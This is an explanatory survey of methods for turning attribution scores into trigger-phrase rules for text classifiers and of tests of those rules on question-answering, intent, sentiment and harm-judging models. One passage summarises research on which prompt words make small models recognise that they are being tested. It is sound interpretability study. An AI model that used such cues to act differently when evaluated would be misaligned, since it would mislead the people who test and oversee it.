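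Attribution highlighted "how many" in questions that the network classified as numeric, which matches the rules people already use. In "what is the total number of points scored?", it highlighted "total number", which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a new rule. They also found an undesirable trigger in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", where the word "charles" contributed to the prediction that the answer would be yes or no. A first name has nothing to do with the type of answer, so the network had probably learned a coincidence in its training questions.

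All of this evidence comes from one figure with nine questions. Sundararajan and colleagues didn't report how many questions contain "total number" or how often the network classifies them as numeric, so readers can't work out the rule's fidelity from the paper. The evidence for "charles" comes from a single question. Its positive score means the name helped raise the yes/no output as the input changed from the all-zero baseline to this question. Adding "charles" to another question might have no effect.

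### From word scores to a rule

Turning such scores into the rule "if the question contains 'total number', the network answers 'number'" takes four steps:

1. Collect the word scores for many questions.
2. Aggregate them, so that each word or phrase has one score per class.
3. Set a threshold that decides which phrases become rules.
4. Test the rules on the network with new questions.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe only how to score single questions. They picked out the phrases without giving a procedure, so readers must decide how to combine scores across questions, where to set the threshold and how to test the result. Later work has filled in these steps differently, and the choices affect which rules are extracted.

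Collecting trigger phrases is harder with current language models because they split text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) studied a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. The model split "unmotivated" into three tokens, so they added up the three attribution scores. In a phrase like "not lazy", the word "not" could receive most of the score, so they used a grammar parser to group the words in such phrases. Someone looking for question triggers would similarly have to join "how" and "many".

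Another choice is whether to keep the scores' signs. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, took absolute values before adding scores, so that positive and negative ones wouldn't cancel. *DBR* (2025), which describes a way to make language models rely less on shortcuts, treats each token's scores as a vector and uses its length. If a word's embedding had only two numbers, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, their sum would be 0 but the length would be 0.71. Both methods find words that matter, but a trigger phrase has to push the network towards a particular class, so a search for triggers needs the signs.

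Adding up a word's attribution scores across questions can favour common words, while averaging them can favour rare ones. Suppose "the" occurs in 1,000 questions with an average score of 0.01, "total number" in 20 with an average of 0.4, and "charles" in one with a score of 0.5. The totals are 10 for "the", 8 for "total number" and 0.5 for "charles", so adding ranks "the" first. Averaging ranks "charles" first. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences makes the averages more stable, but it would also remove "charles", and relying on such a word is the kind of mistake that a person checking the network wants to find.

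*DBR* keeps a fixed number of top-scoring tokens from each input, and Wang and Atanasova keep the top five words. Keeping a fixed number selects words even from a question in which no word had much influence. A minimum score avoids this, but it is comparable between questions only if their scores have similar totals.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, applied all four steps to the related problem of finding which words lead small language models to classify a prompt as a test rather than a request from a real user. They scored 300 prompts on two Phi-3 models, using an all-zero baseline and 50 steps. They combined each token's scores across the prompts, dropped tokens that occurred fewer than three times, and listed the strongest "promoters" (positive scores) and "inhibitors" (negative scores).

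To test the list, they had another language model rewrite 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, replacing promoters with inhibitors of similar meaning. The smaller Phi-3 model changed its answer on 59.5% of the prompts and the larger one on 48.0%. The main comparison has no control in which the editor replaces random words, so the rewriting itself may have caused some of these changes. The same kind of editing changed 39.0% to 56.0% of the answers from four other models, whose scores hadn't contributed to the list. The list may therefore capture what test prompts usually look like more than anything specific to the two Phi-3 networks.

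The scores were also spread over more tokens in the larger model. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in the smaller Phi-3 model and about 45% in the larger. When many words each contribute a little, a short list of trigger phrases leaves out more of the total.

### AND, OR and the missing logic

Even exact scores don't reveal how words interact. Let x be 1 if a question contains "how" and 0 otherwise, and define y the same way for "many". One network might require both words, which is the function xy, while another might need just either one, which is x + y − xy. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1).

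On the straight line between these points, x and y both equal α. For AND, the gradient with respect to x is y, which equals α and averages one half as α goes from 0 to 1. For OR, the gradient is 1 − y, or 1 − α, which also averages one half. The calculation for y is the same.

| Function | Gradient for x on the line | Scores of x and y | Output with x alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: xy | α | ½ and ½ | 0 |
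| OR: x + y − xy | 1 − α | ½ and ½ | 1 |

The gradients rise along the path for AND and fall for OR, but averaging removes this difference. Two words coloured red in a question therefore can't show whether the network needs the whole phrase "how many" or would respond to "many" alone.

The same problem affects every M-of-N rule. Suppose N interchangeable inputs all change from 0 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1. Equal treatment gives them equal scores, and completeness makes the scores add up to 1, so each input gets 1/N. "At least one of three", "at least two of three" and "all three" all produce scores of one third, so we can't recover M from the scores.

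Questions that contain only one of the words can recover some of this information. For the input (1, 0), x scores 0 under AND and 1 under OR. Averaging a word's scores over all questions would obscure this difference, so questions with both words have to be averaged separately from questions with only one. If one word never appears without the other, someone has to alter the questions and see how the network's output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between features or the logic that the network uses.

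### Choosing a baseline for text

All the scores depend on the baseline, and a feature that has the same value in the baseline as in the input always scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal. A slightly altered picture of a microscope can have an output near zero for "elephant", but if it were used as the baseline, the scores would partly reflect the microscope. For images they use a black picture.

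The usual baseline for text is the all-zero embedding, even though it corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

If a classifier outputs probabilities, they add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero. With the four classes shown in the nine questions above, at least one must have a probability of 0.25 or more at the baseline. Suppose the class "text" has a probability of 0.6 at the baseline and 0.9 for some question. The word scores for "text" then add up to 0.3, and the other 0.6 is the baseline probability, which isn't attributed to any word. This baseline probability works like the default rule in a rule set, so a list of trigger phrases is incomplete without it.

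Aghababaei and colleagues tested their agency model, which is based on the transformer RoBERTa, with four baselines: zeros, the average embedding, the padding token that fills out short texts, and the mask token that stands for a hidden word. For each baseline, they removed the highest-scoring words to see how much the output changed, then kept only those words to see how well they preserved it. The mask token was slightly but consistently the worst on both tests, and the other three were nearly equal. The team chose zeros, with 300 steps, because the model's output at that baseline was closest to zero for most text lengths.

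Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue for using the mask as the baseline, at least in models built for it. Their Steerling-8B is trained throughout to fill in masked words, so the mask comes to represent "no information at this position" and the network can handle masked input. RoBERTa was also trained on masked text at first. But a model later trained to rate complete sentences isn't trained to rate masked ones, which may explain why the mask worked badly there. The best baseline probably depends on how the network was trained, so anyone extracting trigger phrases should check whether a different baseline gives the same phrases.

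### How far to trust the scores in a language model

Integrated gradients has a further problem in transformers, which, unlike the classifier in the 2017 experiment, have attention heads. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) traced this problem step by step along the line from zeros to the actual text. Inputs near the all-zero baseline are unlike any text the network has seen. The gradients there are large and fall mostly on the first few tokens, because transformers tend to direct much of their attention to the start of a text whatever it contains. These gradients can dominate the sum. In one example, the city name "Columbia" mattered most for the model's next word, but integrated gradients gave much of the score to words at the beginning.

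Question triggers such as "how many", "when" and "did" usually come at the start of a question, so integrated gradients could highlight them in a transformer partly because of their position. One could check this by putting other words in front of the question and seeing whether the high score moves with "how many" or stays at the start.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the correct next word fell when they set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero. They tested six language models on two tasks, using 20 steps for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did better than choosing tokens at random in all 12 combinations. Compared with multiplying each embedding by its gradient, which takes a single step, it was clearly better in one combination, about equal in five and worse in six. The results depend on how one removes a token. With one small Gemma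 model, integrated gradients was far behind the single-step method on predicting the last word of a passage, but it did about as well when padding tokens replaced the zeros. With a LLaMA model on the same task, it stayed far behind either way. Liu and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, so their results don't directly measure how well signed scores identify triggers for a class.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found that the completeness check can also fail in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of units, called experts. As the input moves along the line, the choice of experts changes abruptly and the output jumps. Completeness requires a continuous function, and gradients don't register jumps. The typical gap between the total of the scores and the true difference was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with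 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps, the usual advice, didn't solve the problem. Holding the choice of experts fixed lowered the gap to 17% at 200 steps.

The order of the scores was still useful. For 91% of the words the model generated, removing tokens in that order affected the output more than removing them in random order. The size of the gap hardly predicted how well the order performed on a given word. The check is therefore good for detecting errors in the calculation, but it can't replace a test of whether the highest-scoring words matter.

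A user who asks a language model to classify a question also has to decide which measure of the output to explain. Nguyen computed scores for the same generated word from its raw output, its probability and the logarithm of its probability. On average, any two versions shared only about two or three of their top five prompt tokens, so this choice alone can change the list of triggers. When the same model was answering a question, the question itself received only 25% of the total score. Most of the rest went to words the model had already generated and to formatting tokens around the conversation.

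Comparing scores with random choices matters for other methods too. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested plain gradients and attention weights on seven language models by keeping only the top 20% of tokens. In 18 of 56 settings, most of them with gradients, these tokens preserved the answer less well than random ones usually did. The gradients often picked function words at the start of a sentence. Replacing the other tokens with words from different texts, instead of deleting them, could reverse the result. For one model and task, the attention weights beat random choices 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement.

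According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods with completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model's output responds to changes near an input. The function from the start of this section helps show why. At x = 2, integrated gradients gives x a score of 1, but moving x to 1.5 or 3 doesn't change the output. The score describes the whole path from the baseline to the input, whereas a trigger rule is usually about nearby questions, such as the same question without the word "total".

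Human judgement of the highlighted words can't replace testing the network. Three psychologists reviewed the word scores that Aghababaei and colleagues had computed for 178 texts, and found that the scores usually picked out the words that express agency, with false alarms in about 20% of the texts. But they counted a word as a false alarm if it shouldn't matter, and the network may have relied on it anyway. Similarly, a reviewer who removed every implausible word from a list of question triggers would also remove "charles". Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between how well the highlighted words matched people's choices and how well those words preserved the model's answer.

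## How well do extracted rules stand in for a text classifier?

One way to test a list of trigger phrases is to classify new texts with the list alone and measure how much performance remains. Murdoch and Szlam (2017) ran this test on reviews and on questions about films in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*. Their networks were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was standard for text before transformers.

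### Splitting the output into one factor per word

An LSTM reads a text word by word and carries a list of numbers, the cell state, from each word to the next. At word t it computes

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜuₜ.

Here uₜ is new content, based on the current word and the network's previous output. The input gate iₜ and the forget gate fₜ, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the new content enters and how much of the old state remains. After the last word, n, the output is hₙ = oₙ tanh(cₙ), where oₙ is another gate and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The probability of class i is proportional to exp(Wᵢhₙ), where Wᵢ holds the weights for that class.

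Murdoch and Szlam credit each word with the change in tanh(c) that happens when the network reads it. The cell state starts at 0, so these changes add up to tanh(cₙ). Exponentials turn sums into products, which makes exp(Wᵢhₙ) the product of one factor per word:

βᵢⱼ = exp(Wᵢoₙ(tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))).

A factor above 1 counts in favour of class i, and a factor below 1 counts against it.

These factors don't account for what the network forgets later. In an invented example with two words, the cell state is a single number, and the class weight and output gate are both 1. The first word brings the cell state to 2. At the second word, the forget gate keeps a tenth of that, 0.2, and the word adds 0.5, making 0.7. The formula gives the first word a factor of exp(0.96) = 2.62 and the second exp(−0.36) = 0.70. The second word therefore appears to count against the class, although it supplied most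 of the final cell state.

The correction replaces each earlier cell state with the part of it that survives to the end. The first word's factor is then exp(tanh(0.2)) = 1.22, and the second word's is exp(tanh(0.7) − tanh(0.2)) = 1.50. With or without the correction, the two factors multiply to 1.83, so the product can't show which pair is better.

### From factors to a ranked list of phrases

To score a phrase for a class, Murdoch and Szlam multiply the factors of its words each time it occurs and average the products. They then divide this average by the corresponding average for the other class.

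Suppose "not worth" occurs in two reviews, again with invented numbers. In the first review, the two words have factors of 1.5 and 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 and 0.8 for "positive", so the products are 3.0 and 0.4. In the second, the factors are 1.25 and 1.6 for "negative" and 0.75 and 0.8 for "positive", so the products are 2.0 and 0.6. The average products are 2.5 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive", which gives "not worth" a score of 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 for "negative". The phrase typically multiplies the odds of a negative answer by about five.

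Scoring every possible phrase would take too long, so the search considers only runs of words whose factors exceed 1.1 for some class. The resulting phrases have one to five words. The top phrases for Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops included "worst customer service ever" and "hidden gem".

The classifier goes down the list from the highest score and outputs the class of the first phrase that appears in the text, regardless of what else the text contains. The fifth phrase therefore decides only texts that contain none of the first four.

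### How much accuracy the phrases keep

Murdoch and Szlam compared phrases based on the corrected factors, the uncorrected factors and plain gradients. The figures are percentages of correct answers on test data.

| Task | LSTM | Corrected factors | Uncorrected factors | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 87.3 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 |
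| WikiMovies questions | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 |

The correction helped on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words and the network can lose information from earlier words. The Stanford task uses single sentences from film reviews, and there the uncorrected factors classified about 22 more of the 1,821 sentences correctly. Naive Bayes, an older method that counts words without regard to order, had reached 82.6% accuracy on the same sentences. Someone who only wants a readable replacement for the LSTM would do better to train a Naive Bayes model directly.

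All these figures are accuracies. Murdoch and Szlam call the rules an approximation of the LSTM but don't report their fidelity, meaning how often the two gave the same answer. For the corrected factors, the accuracies imply a fidelity between 81.8% and 91.2% on Yelp and between 63.5% and 88.9% on the Stanford sentences. The lower limits assume that the rules and the LSTM never misjudged the same text.

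WikiMovies pairs more than 100,000 questions about films with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. The LSTM encodes the question, reads the article with this encoding attached to every word, and estimates whether each candidate, such as a name, is the answer. The extracted rules are phrases with a slot for the answer, such as "written by" followed by a name. They contain words from the article but none from the question, so they don't show how the LSTM recognises that a question asks for a writer.

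The phrases work well where articles use a stock expression. For questions about a film's director, the rules were right 86% of the time and the LSTM 88%. For questions about who acted in a film, the figures were 75% and 84%. The gap was largest for questions about a film's tags (short descriptive labels), where the rules were right 44% of the time and the LSTM 58%. A tag can appear almost anywhere in an article, so there may be no standard phrase in front of it. The top rules for questions about a film's language are mostly names of languages, including Icelandic and Zulu.

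Context caused some of the rules' errors on the Stanford sentences. The rules treat the phrase "is a great" as positive, but one reviewer used it about a great subject that the film had wasted. Another reviewer praised a film as a gorgeous "mess", which the rules treat as negative. The LSTM classified both sentences correctly.

### Rules built on a transformer's neurons

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, built rules from the neurons, or units, of a single layer, and looked for words only afterwards. For every neuron and class, their method searches for the activation threshold t with the highest purity:

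purity(t) = share of the class's inputs with activation of at least t + share of all other inputs with activation below t.

A neuron that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2, and a useless one has a purity of about 1. If a neuron's activation reaches the threshold for 90% of sad tweets and stays below it for 80% of other tweets, its purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. NeuroLogic keeps the neurons with the highest purity for each class and turns each into a true-or-false condition.

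It then records which combinations of conditions occur among the class's inputs. With four neurons, these might be "all four on" and "all on except the third". Each combination becomes one if-then rule, or clause, and a decision tree learner shortens the list. Geng and colleagues don't specify whether a class's inputs are those that belong to it or those that the network assigns to it. If they are those that belong to it, the method is designed more for accuracy than for fidelity to the network.

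For tabular data, another decision tree translates each neuron's condition into conditions on the input features. Geng and colleagues compared the results with those of ECLAIRE and CGXplain on four of the tasks from the ECLAIRE experiments. ECLAIRE learns rules from every hidden layer, and CGXplain, a 2023 method, uses linear programming.

| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity, rules, seconds | CGXplain: fidelity, rules, seconds | NeuroLogic: fidelity, rules, seconds |
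|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%, 87, 6 | 92.4%, 4, 9 | 90.3%, 11, 1 |
| MB-ER | 94.7%, 48, 124 | 94.7%, 6, 463 | 92.7%, 6, 6 |
| MB-HIST | 89.4%, 30, 175 | 89.1%, 5, 285 | 92.0%, 4, 2 |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 392, 240 | 91.5%, 7, 45 | 90.8%, 6, 17 |

NeuroLogic's clear advantage is speed. It has the highest fidelity only on MB-HIST, where its 90.7% accuracy is slightly below what always predicting the larger class would achieve.

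Geng and colleagues also report that NeuroLogic's rules are much shorter, averaging 2.7 conditions on MB-HIST against 27.8 for CGXplain, but these figures probably don't measure the same thing. They list ECLAIRE at 263 conditions per rule on XOR, a task with ten features. That looks like the total for all 87 rules, or about three conditions each. NeuroLogic's 6.8 on XOR can't be a total, because it has about 11 rules and each needs at least one condition. If CGXplain's figures are also totals, its rules average about 5.3 conditions on MB-HIST and 1.6 on MAGIC, compared with 2.7 and 3.6 for NeuroLogic.

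The text experiment used DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and 66 million parameters, trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Geng and colleagues extracted a separate set of rules from each layer. The rules' accuracy rose from 38.9% for the first layer to 62.8% for the third and 80.58% for the sixth, compared with 80.59% for the network itself. The sixth layer's rules had 114 clauses.

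Geng and colleagues give no fidelity for the tweets. With these accuracies, the rules and the network must both be right on at least 61.2% of tweets, but they could disagree on all the others. The real agreement is probably much higher, because only a small final step separates the sixth layer from the network's answer. The rules therefore replace very little of the network, and applying them requires running all six layers first.

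To connect the neurons to words, the method masks one word of a tweet at a time. If this switches a neuron's condition from true to false, the method links the word to the neuron and records where the word appears, such as near the end of the sentence or after the verb. For sadness, the first two layers yielded mostly function words such as "the" and "of", while the last two yielded "sad", "depression", "lost" and "nightmare".

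The resulting word list did much worse than the rules over neurons. Its F1 score for finding sad tweets was 0.499. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are sad with the share of sad tweets that the list flags, and its maximum is 1. The list still did better than EmoLex, a general dictionary of emotion words compiled by people, which scored 0.297. But most of the neuron rules' accuracy seems to depend on something that single words don't capture.

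Masking one word at a time also misses some links. If either "sad" or "depressing" is enough to activate a neuron, masking one of them in a tweet that contains both leaves the neuron active. Some links have more evidence than others. Masking "sad" near the end of a sentence switched off one sadness neuron in the sixth layer in 21 of 27 cases. In the fifth layer, the neuron with the highest purity responds to joyful tweets, and its link to "today" rests on a single case. That link may be a coincidence, as may the one to "charles" in the question classifier.

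### Rules for intent classifiers

Intent classifiers, which are similar to question classifiers, sort requests to a chatbot by what the user wants, such as playing a song or booking a table. People can usually identify the intent from a few words. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, reduced requests from the SNIPS dataset to the main verb and related words such as its object, an average of 3.4 words per request. People who saw only these words chose the right intent 97.8% of the time.

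A network may rely on words other than those a person would choose as triggers. In a set of airline questions, the transformer BERT often misclassified questions about aircraft, such as one about the types of aircraft at Charlotte airport, as questions about the airport. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya attribute this to the unequal numbers of training examples for the two intents. A list of sensible trigger words would therefore have low fidelity to BERT on such questions.

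In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity for intent classifiers and several other kinds of classifier. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for each of nine tasks. To get readable conditions, they converted the activations at each position of a text into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The conversion uses a fixed matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. For example, the variable "bad" is on for a text if "bad" is among the top three words at any position in any chosen layer.

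J-Miner ranks these variables by how much they differ between the classes that the classifier assigns, and keeps the top 16. It then fits a scorecard to predict the classifier's answer rather than the correct label. The scorecard gives each variable a weight and adds up the weights of those that are on. For comparison, Gao and colleagues also fitted scorecards to 16 words that occur in the texts.

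| Task | Fidelity with internal variables | Fidelity with literal words |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Formality | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Hate speech | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| SNIPS, three intents | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| SNIPS, seven intents | 86.3% | 81.7% |

Literal words do almost as well as internal variables on the intent tasks, but 29.5 percentage points worse on toxicity. Trigger words are therefore more reasonable as rules for intents than for tone. With seven intents, both kinds of rule still fall well short of the classifier, perhaps because 16 variables allow little more than two per intent. The classifier was right on 98.2% of those requests, and the scorecard with internal variables on 85.0%.

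The scorecards matched the classifiers less often when the classifiers were wrong. Across the six two-class tasks (the first six in the table), they reproduced 66.2% of the classifiers' 281 errors and, judging from the published figures, about 90% of their correct answers. Scorecards with the same variables but with weights refitted to the correct labels still reproduced 63.7% of the errors. That is 179 errors, only seven fewer than the scorecards fitted to the classifiers' own answers.

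The variable names can also mislead a reader. When a variable was on, the text contained the word it was named after only 9.8% of the time on average. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was on because of the words "dark" and "shameless". A rule that mentions "hate" therefore doesn't test for the word itself, and a person can't apply it by reading the text. When Gao and colleagues counted a variable as on only if its word was present, average fidelity on the two-class tasks fell from 88.8% to 63.3%.

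They also trained a small separate network to predict the 16 variables from the text, and applied the unchanged scorecards to these predictions. Average fidelity rose to 91.1%, even though the predictions matched all 16 variables on only 18.4% of texts. The scorecards agreed with the classifiers more often when some of the scorecards' inputs were wrong, so high fidelity isn't evidence that the variables have the values found inside the classifier.

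### Rules made of concepts

A person can check a condition such as "the request concerns violence" without access to the network. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extracted rules made of such conditions from Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that judge whether text is harmful, in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. Another language model proposes concepts for and against each judgement. The method keeps the concepts that fit the words that most influenced the judge, then merges similar concepts across many examples. The resulting rules have the form "harmful if the text requests a weapon, despite a video game context".

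Across seven datasets, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% for Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for LlamaGuard. The highest figures come partly from datasets such as HarmBench, which consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labels everything harmful would probably match the judge on most of them. The concept-based rules weren't consistently more faithful than an older method that builds decision trees from influential words. The older method had lower fidelity for Granite Guardian on six datasets and the same on the seventh, but higher fidelity for LlamaGuard on five.

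Gajcin et al. then gave 18 colleagues one of the two kinds of rules and asked them to predict a judge's decisions on ten prompts. Those with concept rules were right 60% of the time, and those with word rules 58%. Guessing between two answers would be right about 50% of the time. No group made predictions without rules, so we can't tell from the study whether either kind helped.

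## What happens when question rules are tested by changing the question?

A rule about question words predicts how editing a question will affect the answer. If a network relies on only two words of a question, replacing the others should leave its answer unchanged. If "many" triggers numerical answers, adding it to a question about colours should cause mistakes. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to find the words that influenced three question-answering systems, then edited questions to see whether the answers changed as expected. All three systems were strong for 2017 and 2018 but much simpler than current models.

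### Deleting and replacing words

The first system answers questions about photographs. An LSTM processes the question and directs attention over the image, and the network selects one of the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. It answered 61.1% of the test questions correctly. The baseline for the word scores was an empty question with the same image, so they measured only what the words contributed.

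The network correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" Only a few words in the question, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. When the team changed low-scoring words, the network still answered "very", even to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building?"

For a larger test, the team listed the words that most often had the top score and deleted all other words from every question. When only the word "color" was kept, the network preserved more than half of its original accuracy. Most questions don't contain "color" and so became empty, but the network preserved 44.3% of its accuracy even when every question was empty. In absolute terms, it was right about 27% of the time with empty questions and over 30% with "color" kept. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that it relied largely on the image. Always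 answering "yes" would also be right for many yes/no questions, so a default answer may explain part of the result.

The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The team suspected that the network uses such words to determine the type of answer, then selects from the few answers of that type that suit the image. If so, part of the network works like a question classifier with trigger words.

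They also replaced the subject of each question with one of ten nouns that consistently had low scores, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The network kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Some of these answers were still reasonable. For example, if the answer to "is there a giraffe in the kitchen?" is "no", it is also "no" for "is there a childhood in the kitchen?" The figure therefore overstates how often the network wrongly ignored the subject.

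### Adding phrases without content

Next, the team prefixed the questions with phrases that shouldn't affect the answer. Three phrases contained words with high scores, and three control phrases did not.

| Phrase in front of the question | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| in not a lot of words | High-scoring words | 35.5% |
| in not many words | High-scoring words | 32.5% |
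| what is the answer to | High-scoring words | 31.7% |
| tell me | Control | 51.3% |
| answer this | Control | 55.7% |
| answer this for me | Control | 49.8% |

The paper also gives combined figures of 19% for the high-scoring phrases and 46.9% for the controls. These apparently count a question as right only if the network answers it correctly with all three phrases.

The second system, Neural Programmer, answered questions about tables with 33.5% accuracy. Four phrases with misleading trigger words, placed before or after the question, reduced this to 3.3% in combination, while the two control phrases reduced it to 27.1%. Combining more phrases gives more chances for an error, so it is fairer to compare the control phrases with two of the misleading ones, which reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

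### The right nation for the wrong reason

Neural Programmer turns a question into a short program of table operations. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the program excluded the table's last row, took the first of the remaining rows, and printed that row's nation. It gave the right answer because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. If someone sorted the table alphabetically, the same program would probably return the wrong nation.

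The scores revealed this problem. "Gold" counted strongly in favour of the operation that takes the first row, while "most", which calls for a maximum, counted against it. The team ran the network on an existing set of perturbed tables to find out how often it depended on the arrangement of a table. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, a loss of almost a third of the answers that the ordinary test had counted as correct.

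The operation that excludes the last row has a similar origin. On tables with column names like "rank", "gold" and "silver", the network tended to select this operation even when the question was empty. Medal tables often end with a row of totals, which the program should skip. But the network responded to the column names rather than the table's contents, so it could also skip the last row of a table without totals.

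### Predicting which distractions work

The third system finds the answer to a question in a paragraph of text. Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that such systems often fail when someone adds a sentence to the paragraph that resembles an answer but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 of these additions, 508 of which misled the network. They expected an addition not to mislead the network if it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question.

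The additions that lacked such a word failed to mislead the network 63% of the time, and the others failed 40% of the time. These percentages imply groups of about 400 and 600. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't mislead the network, but a version with "Australia" did.

This is weaker evidence than the prefix tests. A sentence that shares more words with the question is more likely to mislead a network anyway, and the team didn't check whether low-scoring nouns predicted the outcome equally well. In the "Australia" example, they also moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, which may have contributed to the change.

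### Are the edited questions too strange?

Mudrakarta and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may seem unrealistic. When an edited question asks how fast bricks are speaking, a network might get it wrong because the question is unlike the training data, not because of a particular word.

The control phrases partly address this objection. Of two four-word prefixes for the image questions, "answer this for me" lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and "in not many words" lowered it by 28.6. If both are equally strange, strangeness accounts for about 40% of the second drop and the choice of words for the rest. But "in not many words" may be a stranger way to begin a question, and with only three handwritten phrases of each type, the exact share is uncertain.

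The deletion and replacement tests had no such controls. The strangeness of the altered questions can't easily explain the results, because it should make a network fail, but the network kept giving the same answers. However, a network that guesses from the image when the question is only "color" might still use the other words when given the full question. These tests show that the network can give the same answers without the deleted words, but not that it ignores those words when they are present.

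Some of the edits were ordinary. Rearranging a table doesn't change the question. Deleting words like "at" and "the" from the table questions, which people often leave out when they type a search, lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" had triggered one of the operations, and without it the network gave a wrong answer.

Another way to control for strangeness is to compare two ways of deleting about the same number of words. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, removed 40% of the words from student essays, starting with those that had the lowest attribution scores. One network's marks changed by less than 1%, whereas they had fallen by 20% in earlier work that deleted a similar number of words. Both methods badly damaged the essays, so the difference suggests that the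 attributions identified words that had little effect on the network's marks.

### Do current models still ignore question words?

Current language models can also answer some multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer choices, and all of them did better than chance. GPT-5 was right on 55.7% of grade-school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

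The models' written reasoning suggests that they don't always rely on superficial cues when answering without the question. In some cases they tried to reconstruct the missing question, and when the answer was right, the reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time. In other cases the cue was superficial. For a hidden question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" because the other choices were kitchen items. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", the model picked "glass bottle" instead. Most models were far more accurate on the science questions when the question was included, so they do use it when it is available.

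Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, withheld the image instead of the question. Six open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of ordinary questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. These models need the image, but so did the 2018 network, and the experiment doesn't measure how much they use the question.

The form of a question can matter more than its words. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on real riddles but 50.7% on questions that looked like riddles and had literal answers. The models treated about half of the literal questions as if they contained a trick, though Gemini 3.1 Pro usually treated them as literal.

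In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately made models depend on sentence form. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people and other subjects, using a separate sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, 93% when antonyms replaced key words, and 40% when the facts appeared in the pattern of another kind. In the paper's most striking example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this was not typical. With random words in the usual pattern, the largest model was right only 13% of the time. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on sentence patterns, but not how often they do so in ordinary training.

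Even recent commercial models often fail to account for "not" in a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%. When the answers changed, at least 87% stayed in the right category, such as another city. The models thus followed the words that set the type of answer more reliably than they followed "not".

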